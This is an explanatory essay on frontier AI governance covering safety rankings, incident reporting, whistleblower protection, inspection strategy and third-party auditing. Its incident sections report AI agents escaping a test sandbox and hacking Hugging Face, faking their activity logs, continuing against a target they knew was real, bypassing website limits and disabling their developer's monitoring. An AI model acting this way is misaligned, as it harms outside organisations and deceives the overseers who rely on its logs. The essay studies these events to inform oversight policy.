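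Companies can also change a promise instead of breaking it. Gallagher reports that just before California's disclosure law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. The framework was much less detailed than Anthropic's voluntary policy and set no binding mitigations for its risk levels. Anthropic could therefore break one of the voluntary policy's more detailed promises without breaking the law, which leaves more work for watchdogs.

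### Scoring openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company could then respond to its draft score.

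The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Only four companies evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their mitigations worked.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. But Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025 and made several others stricter, so companies might have scored lower even if they had disclosed just as much. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

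A company can be open without being safe. The Future of Life Institute gives DeepSeek an F for safety, but DeepSeek is in the same middle group as OpenAI and Google for transparency, partly because it lets anyone download its model and describes how the model was built. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, so the company's excellent transparency score may be weak evidence of how well companies manage much larger and more dangerous systems.

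### How far to trust the scores

Both indexes depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are true, and it can't judge how well companies protect their models from theft because companies rarely disclose enough. Researchers may also miss information that is already public. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to repeat their search on six companies that hadn't prepared their own reports. On average, the agent found more information than the researchers had on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and less on 8.

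Scores also depend on how much weight each domain gets. In the Safety Index, xAI got an F for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-. Without that domain, the three companies would be almost level. A single reviewer can also change the ranking. If three people grade a domain and one changes a C to an F, the domain score falls by 0.67 and the overall score by 0.11, much more than the 0.01 that separates Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Large gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, are more trustworthy than small ones.

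A ranking can also make the best company in a poor field look better than it is. The institute tries to avoid this by having reviewers grade against absolute standards, which is why Anthropic came first with only a C+. But Anthropic could lose 0.37 points and still come first, so a company that cares only about its rank has little reason to improve once it has a clear lead. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than others even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

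The people who produce the rankings have their own views, and some have ties to the industry and its regulators. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and the institute lists that call among its own projects. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. One of the Transparency Index's leaders helped write the EU's code of practice, and another researcher on the team took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

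A strict panel would probably lower every company's grade, which would affect the companies' order less than the overall level of the grades. If the reviewers had graded everyone one grade higher, Anthropic would have 3.66 and Mistral 1.33, with the same gap between them. Bias could still change the order if reviewers favoured companies whose leaders talk about extinction the way the reviewers do.

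### Do rankings change what companies do?

The best evidence from AI comes from the Transparency Index. It used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, and between those years companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. They clearly responded to the researchers' requests, though publishing a fact takes much less effort than making a model safer. In 2025, companies gained almost 10 points on average after seeing their draft scores, partly by correcting or clarifying what they had already disclosed.

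Companies may be losing interest, however. Fourteen prepared reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven did for 2025. One told the researchers it was too busy. Wan and colleagues also note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The evidence that the Safety Index influences companies is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, citing the fact that more than half had taken part. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, so participation didn't increase. Meta's rise might be a response to its poor grade in December, but the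 reviewers link its change of attitude to new leadership, and companies were also preparing for American and European laws.

Studies of other industries have compared rated companies with unrated ones. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred companies whose environmental records an independent agency had graded for investors. Companies that got poor first ratings later improved more than the others, especially where improvement was cheap or regulation was strict. This is fairly good evidence that an outside group without legal powers can influence companies. However, investors used those ratings to choose shares, and it is unclear how many customers or investors choose an AI company by its safety grade.

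One famous success of public grading now looks doubtful. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, according to *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003). But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that hospital cases fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, probably because a large salmonella outbreak had ended.

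Ratings can also do harm. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, some hospitals and surgeons avoided the sickest patients. Health outcomes worsened overall, at least in the short run. An AI developer could similarly improve its record by running only the tests its models are likely to pass.

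## Incident reports and employees who speak up

A company can choose tests that are likely to earn it a good ranking, but it has less control over real failures. An incident report is a notice to an authority or shared body that something has caused harm or nearly did. When many firms each contribute to the danger, these reports let all of them learn from one firm's mistake.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

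Pooling reports also speeds up learning. If ten firms each have one near miss a year, a shared record will contain ten after a single year, while a firm that knows only about its own near misses would need ten years to see that many. The record can also reveal a common cause. If five developers hire the same contractor to run their tests, each might dismiss a single odd failure as bad luck, but anyone who read all five reports would start by examining the contractor.

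### How aviation collects its near misses

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database.

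The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days also avoids a fine or suspension, if the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and deliberate rule-breaking gets no protection.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. Denmark's experience suggests that legal protection is a large part of why people report. After Denmark made reporting confidential and free of punishment in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, an increase surely too large to be explained by greater danger alone.

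The effect of reporting on accidents is harder to establish. The industry and the FAA jointly estimated that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, but airlines also adopted better warning equipment and training in those years. Reporting probably helped, though nobody has separated its effect from that of the other changes. The number of reports also can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common, because people choose whether to report.

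### The Hugging Face breach

Frontier AI had its own widely publicised near miss in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The broadcaster KQED reports in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had apparently reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

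The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents, programs that act on their own to reach a goal, took part in the attack. It lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

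That announcement alerted other developers, whereas United's internal warning had not alerted TWA. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within another day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

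The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic and its testing contractor left an internet connection open by mistake and told the models that everything was simulated. Anthropic therefore sees its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. This is only partly reassuring, since one model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway.

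Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September, CBS News reported in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. In October, Anthropic added that Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions, and it cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's (2026) *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

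At least three leading developers have therefore had comparable incidents. The other developers' silence is only weak evidence that they have had none. KQED made this point in July, when Meta was also still silent. Anthropic's incidents would probably have remained unknown if it hadn't looked for them.

### Where reporting breaks down

For a report to make the industry safer, someone has to notice the incident, tell an authority and get the authority to recognise its importance. Other firms then have to learn about it, and someone has to act against any that ignore the lesson. In 2026 there were problems at every step.

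Noticing an incident is difficult because serious failures can be very rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or one in 23,501. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking a random tenth of the runs would still have missed all six about half the time. Signs of an incident can also be hard to interpret. Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, two months before it understood what its agents were doing.

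Next, the developer must have a duty to report. The laws differ in what they count as an incident and how long they allow:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of a model; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code of practice, serious cybersecurity breaches |
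| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

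The clause on deception is less clear. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED concludes that the law exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report this deception if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's code comes closer to covering the breach, because it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a developer must report within five days.

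Near misses are valuable because they happen before anyone is hurt, so a law that requires reports only after deaths will collect very few of them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, but only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover an attack on Hugging Face but not agents that disable their own developer's monitoring, which OpenAI reported finding among its internal agents in October, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

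Even the reports California receives may contain little information. Under the law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, including the victims of an attack. NASA's analysts, by comparison, include experienced pilots and air traffic controllers, who can call the person who filed a report to ask what happened.

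The slowest step is telling other firms. The state can pass reports to lawmakers, the governor and other government bodies, and from 2027 it must produce a yearly summary with the details combined and the names removed. The law has no procedure for warning other developers sooner. If a company reported an incident the day after one summary, other developers might not hear about it from the state for a year, and they might release several new models in that time. If no incident in 2026 met the threshold, the first summary could accurately record none, despite what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed voluntarily.

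Voluntary disclosure was much faster, but the company decided how much detail to give. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes other companies' leaders pressing OpenAI to explain how the breach happened. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" but initially gave no date.

### Suing one company for an industry's problem

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach in September and served a subpoena on September 30. His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI.

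The suit doesn't depend on whether the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a much older legal concept that covers activities endangering the community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to give full details and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

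Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that civil penalties can reach $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two named defendants and 80 incidents, the penalties would total at most $400,000 if the court counted each incident once, but they could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. An order to change its testing would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

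OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This objection has some merit. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), four days after Anthropic had publicly disclosed its own incidents. Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

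But a shared problem doesn't excuse a company's own conduct. As in Thompson's oil spill example, a court can ask whether one company skipped the usual precautions. How OpenAI handled the warning signs and what it told the public are questions about OpenAI alone.

How much the suit helps the public depends mostly on how other developers respond. If ten firms are equally risky, making one completely safe reduces the total risk by the same amount as scaring all ten into cutting theirs by a tenth. A clear ruling on how to contain dangerous tests could prompt those wider cuts, whereas a private settlement would give other firms little guidance.

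The suit could also lead other developers to decide that it is safer not to count their failures, because the figure of 80 that Bonta uses as evidence against OpenAI came from the company's own answers. To avoid this, the court would have to make clear that companies are liable for ignoring or hiding failures, not for keeping a good record of them.

In principle, a case against several companies would better suit an industry-wide fault. Mills reports that consumer and digital safety groups sued five large AI companies in November, seeking a freeze on training and deployment. That is a lot to ask of a court, and the plaintiffs might need to show how each company's conduct contributed to the danger. A law covering every developer would avoid that difficulty.

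### Employees who speak up

Employees can supply facts missing from a company's reports. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm had an unlucky accident or ignored six weeks of warnings, but the employees who received those warnings can. Even the outside investigators whom OpenAI let in covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, according to Mission Local.

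In other industries, employees often expose wrongdoing that official watchdogs miss. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. In health care, where the law often lets whistleblowers claim a share of the money recovered, the figure for employees was 41%, which suggests that rewards matter. Insiders may do less well in AI, because an unsafe test is harder to recognise than fraud.

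AI companies have sometimes used financial threats to discourage employees from speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists exposed them.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report.

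The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The final definition leaves out most of a developer's own engineers, as well as the contractors and unpaid advisers an earlier draft had included. A network technician who noticed strange traffic leaving a test environment might not qualify, and someone at an outside testing firm like the one involved in Anthropic's incidents would not.

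Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or legal violation, so the excluded engineers have some protection. But it does little for them when a practice is dangerous but legal. The EU's whistleblower rules also cover contractors, volunteers and job applicants, but they too concern breaches of the law.

The chance that someone reports a serious problem depends heavily on how many people have legal protection. If 50 people know about the problem and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only ten of them have legal protection and the other 40 stay silent, that chance falls to 18%.

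Employees can give a regulator details to check, such as when a warning arrived, who read it and what they did next. But they can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and few can compare their employer with its rivals. More than 1,000 AI employees signed a public call for a way to slow development, which shows widespread concern but not which company is the most careless. A regulator should not assume that the company with the most whistleblowers is the worst, since people may feel safest speaking up there.

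### Why the most careful firm can look worst

Companies' incident reports are distorted in the same way. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. If one finds 90% of them and reports 18, while the other finds 10% and reports two, the first looks nine times as dangerous. Even if the first halved its incidents, it would still report nine, compared with the other's two.

OpenAI's 80 losses of control and Anthropic's handful of break-ins don't show which company is safer. OpenAI's figure may include events that never reached another organisation's systems, while Anthropic's first search covered only hacking tests and looked for unauthorised access to the internet. Neither number means much unless the reader knows how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it searched.

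Regulators could make the figures fairer by requiring companies to publish how much they searched alongside the number of incidents they found. Anthropic's first review, for example, found about 43 harmful runs per million examined. Regulators could also record who noticed each incident first. A developer that finds 18 of its 20 incidents itself has a better monitoring system than one that knows of only two, both from victims' complaints. By this measure, Anthropic did well on its first three incidents and OpenAI did badly on the Hugging Face incident, though Anthropic had the advantage of OpenAI's warning.

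### Confidentiality, immunity and penalties for silence

A developer that has found an incident must decide whether to report it. Say that reporting would cost it $5 million in lost business and legal trouble, and that if it stays silent there is a 10% chance that someone finds out. It would then lose the same $5 million and pay a fine, F. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.1 × (5 + F) million dollars, so reporting is cheaper only if F is more than $45 million. Either better detection or confidentiality would bring that figure down:

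| Cost of reporting | Chance that silence fails | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | More than $45 million |
| $5 million | 50% | More than $5 million |
| $0.5 million | 10% | Any fine at all |

California's maximum fine of $1 million would be enough only in the last case. Confidentiality is therefore a powerful remedy, and SB 53 provides some of it by exempting incident reports from public records requests. But it is much harder to keep a few frontier developers anonymous than hundreds of thousands of pilots and controllers. If a summary said that a developer's agents had attacked a website that hosts AI models, most rivals would guess which company it was.

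Confidentiality also keeps information from the public and from victims. Hugging Face's chief executive called in August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose when their agents hack someone. One compromise would require developers to tell the victims immediately, send full details to the regulator and share the technical lesson with other developers within days. The public could learn the developer's name once the victims had repaired their systems.

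SB 53's section on incident reports offers no immunity, so a developer has to consider whether the state might use a report against it. Under a limited immunity modeled on aviation's rules, a company that promptly reported an accidental near miss and fixed the cause could avoid a fine for that event. Deliberate violations and harm to others would not be protected, so the Hugging Face breach would not qualify. Aviation's five-year condition is also worth copying, because without it a company could report the same failure repeatedly and never be fined.

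None of these remedies helps if a company doesn't look for incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that keeps poor records may never have to report anything. A heavier fine for hiding known incidents could even give developers more reason not to look. The law would have to require them to monitor their models during testing, keep the logs and search them. Someone outside the company would then need to check the search, because a report of no incidents looks the same whether or not the search was thorough.

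## Auditing and inspecting many firms with few inspectors

Few people have both the skill and the access to check whether a frontier developer has searched its records properly. A regulator responsible for many developers must therefore decide which to examine, how often, and whom to send.

### When inspection deters

Becker (1968) set out the basic economics in *Crime and Punishment*. A firm that cares only about money follows a rule if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is at least as large as its gain from cheating.

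Suppose ten firms can each gain 10 a year by skipping a safeguard, and the regulator can carry out two inspections a year. If it picks two firms at random, and an inspection always exposes cheating, each firm that cheats has a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty must be at least 50 to deter cheating. If the law caps penalties at 30, the chance of getting caught must be at least one in three, which would take more than three inspections a year. With only two, a firm that cheats gains 10 and expects to pay 6, so all ten cheat.

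A regulator with a single known suspect can inspect that firm every year and still have one visit left, so a penalty of 10 is enough. With ten equally likely suspects, the penalty must be five times as large.

When penalties are too low, a regulator can sometimes do better by concentrating inspections on some firms than by treating all of them alike. If it can inspect only two of ten firms a year, equal treatment gives each a one-in-five chance of inspection, which may be too low to deter any of them. The regulator could instead draw six firms by lot each January, announce their names and inspect two of them that year. Those six would comply because they each face a one-in-three chance, while the other four would cheat. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, use similar reasoning to explain why police announce crackdowns on speeding in some places instead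 of patrolling thinly everywhere. Six compliant firms are much better than none if the total harm is the sum of what each firm causes. They help less against misuse, because an attacker can go to one of the other four.

Good records let one inspection uncover cheating from several years. Suppose firms must keep full logs for five years, and inspectors can find old cheating in them. A firm that cheats this year could then be caught in any of five yearly draws. Its chance of getting caught is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so a penalty of 15 is enough. This approach suits AI because most of the work happens on computers that can record it, although a company or its AI agents could falsify the logs.

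Inspection cannot deter a violation if the penalty is smaller than the gain, as may well be the case with the American states' fines. The EU can fine a developer with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion, which would deter violations that gain the developer up to $300 million if the chance of detection is 20%. If inspectors notice only half the violations in front of them, the limit falls to $150 million.

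### Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator that can inspect two of ten firms a year could choose them by lottery or visit them all in a fixed order. Either way, each firm would be inspected once every five years on average. With a fixed order, a firm that had just been inspected could relax for four years, unless inspectors looked back through its records. Under a lottery, it would face a 20% chance of inspection the next year. A lottery also requires no knowledge of the firms and leaves officials no room for favouritism.

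A regulator could instead concentrate on the largest or most capable developers. Size is a reasonable guide to the risk of everyday accidents, and capability is probably a better guide to the risk of loss of control. Neither is much help in predicting misuse, where the firm with the weakest filters matters most. If the regulator always inspected the same two firms, the other eight would also face no risk of inspection. If it assigned one inspection at random between the top two firms and the other among the remaining eight, each of the top two would have a 50% chance of being inspected and each of the others a 12.5% chance. With penalties capped at 30, this would deter the top two but none of the others.

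Some evidence suggests that inspections can work better when officials choose the targets than when targets are picked at random. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at some factories. The extra visits were random, and they improved compliance only slightly. The regulator had found more of the extreme polluters through the inspections it chose itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

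An AI regulator starts with less evidence of violations than a pollution regulator, whose officials may see black smoke from the road. Nobody outside an AI developer can see that it skipped a test. Random inspections would therefore be more useful in the first few years, partly because the regulator would learn from them what to look for.

#### By past record

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed how a regulator can use firms' records to get more from weak penalties. The scheme helps to explain why many American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though regulators rarely fined them. For the ten firms, with penalties still capped at 30, it could work like this:

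1. The regulator divides the firms into a lenient group, where each has a 15% chance of inspection every year, and a strict group, where the chance is 30%.
2. A firm caught cheating in the lenient group pays nothing but moves to the strict group.
3. A firm caught cheating in the strict group pays 30 and stays there.
4. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient group.

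A firm has three main options:

| What the firm does | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Always complies | 10 |
| Always cheats, and so ends up in the strict group for good | 9 |
| Cheats in the lenient group and complies in the strict group | 3.3 |

The third option is the cheapest, so every firm chooses it. In the long run, a third of the firms are in the strict group and comply, and the scheme uses exactly two inspections a year. Random inspection with the same budget and the same cap gets no compliance. Firms in the strict group comply both to avoid the fine and to get out of the group. The fine alone would not be enough, because a firm that cheats there expects to pay only 9 to save 10.

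The scheme's weakness is that two-thirds of the firms are cheating at any time. That may be tolerable for river pollution, but it is hard to accept where one failure could be catastrophic. An AI regulator would also have to define a bad record carefully. If it counted incident reports, it would move the developers that search hardest for their own failures into the strict group. Counting the problems that inspectors find themselves would be fairer.

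#### By tip-off

Employees, customers and rivals can tell a regulator where to look. Suppose the regulator inspects one firm at random and saves its other inspection for tip-offs, and that a cheating firm has a 30% chance of prompting a credible tip-off. If only one firm cheats, it has a 37% chance of being caught (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). With a penalty of 30, the firm can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating.

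If all ten firms cheat, however, the regulator will receive about three tip-offs a year and have only one inspection to follow them up. Each firm's chance of getting caught drops to about 19%, which makes cheating worthwhile again. The same two inspections can therefore prevent cheating in an industry that already complies, but they can't stop it once it is widespread. A regulator that starts work after cheating has spread needs more inspectors at first than it will need later.

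### How chemical-weapons inspectors choose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons combines several of these methods. It checks that countries obey the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which lets inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants to make sure nobody is secretly making weapons. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, and in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic the organisation visited 241 a year, or about one in twenty.

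The convention first sorts plants by danger:

| Type of site | Visits per year before the pandemic |
|---|---|
| Small facilities allowed to make actual warfare agents, for example to test protective equipment | 11 |
| Plants that handle close ingredients of weapons with few commercial uses | 42 |
| Plants that make dangerous chemicals with large commercial uses, such as phosgene | 19 |
| Plants that make other organic chemicals | 169 |

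Sites in the two most dangerous groups have a much higher chance of a visit. For the rest, the convention requires a weighted lottery. A computer picks plants at random, but gives more weight to those whose products or equipment look easier to misuse, and spreads the visits across countries. Every plant therefore has some chance of inspection, and no government has grounds to complain that inspectors singled it out.

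The convention also caps the number of these lottery visits a country must accept each year at three plus 5% of its declared plants, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants can receive eight visits, covering 8% of them, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, covering 2%. The countries with the most places to hide a weapons programme therefore have the smallest share of their plants inspected. Plants in the lottery get five days' notice, which is enough time to tidy up paperwork but probably not to remove a production line.

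Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because it would have meant publicly accusing another government and risking being wrong. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by acting on tip-offs itself, without naming whoever sent them.

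Frontier AI has far fewer sites than the chemical industry. A permanent team of six inspectors at each of the five leading American developers would require only 30 people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors full-time at every nuclear power plant, and the industry also runs its own peer inspections. The harder problem is finding 30 people who know enough to notice what is wrong and don't depend on the companies they inspect.

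### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many governments save on inspectors by making firms hire private auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please their clients. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. An honest but damning report could cost it $10 million. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for writing one must be at least $100 million to deter the auditor.

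Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an earlier experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The state already required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Of 473 factories, the researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes:

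- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, instead of a fee from the factory.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives rather than their competence.

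Pollution also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the old. If factories' emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

This is unusually strong evidence, because factories were assigned to the new audit system at random, which rules out most other explanations. But the system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random and how much came from the repeat measurements or the pay. Gujarat's auditors also had clear limits to check and instruments to check them with. Their reports went to a regulator that could punish factories, and honest audits might have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

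### The White House accord

The main American plan for auditing frontier AI resembles Gujarat's old system. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

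Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Mistral did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. The six signers are Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, and the five American companies among the nine in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The other four companies in the index all got a D- or an F.

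*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, including unintended hacking. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. Finally, an independent board committee should receive all the findings and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

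The original text had no timetable. In December the signers agreed on one with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
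| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The accord sets no deadline for the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor in December and still have no findings a year later. It also has no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

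By the deterrence condition, audits deter nothing if the penalty is zero, however good the auditors are. Companies may still take audits seriously because a good report could win over cautious customers, and because ignoring an auditor's warning would leave evidence for a court to find after an accident. But the risk of leaving such evidence also encourages a company to hire an auditor who gives few warnings.

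Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Two developers could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the auditors' work.

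Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment and would probably gain from rules requiring accredited auditors. The criticism is still sound, and Gujarat's experience supports it. But Desai's remedies let developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat.

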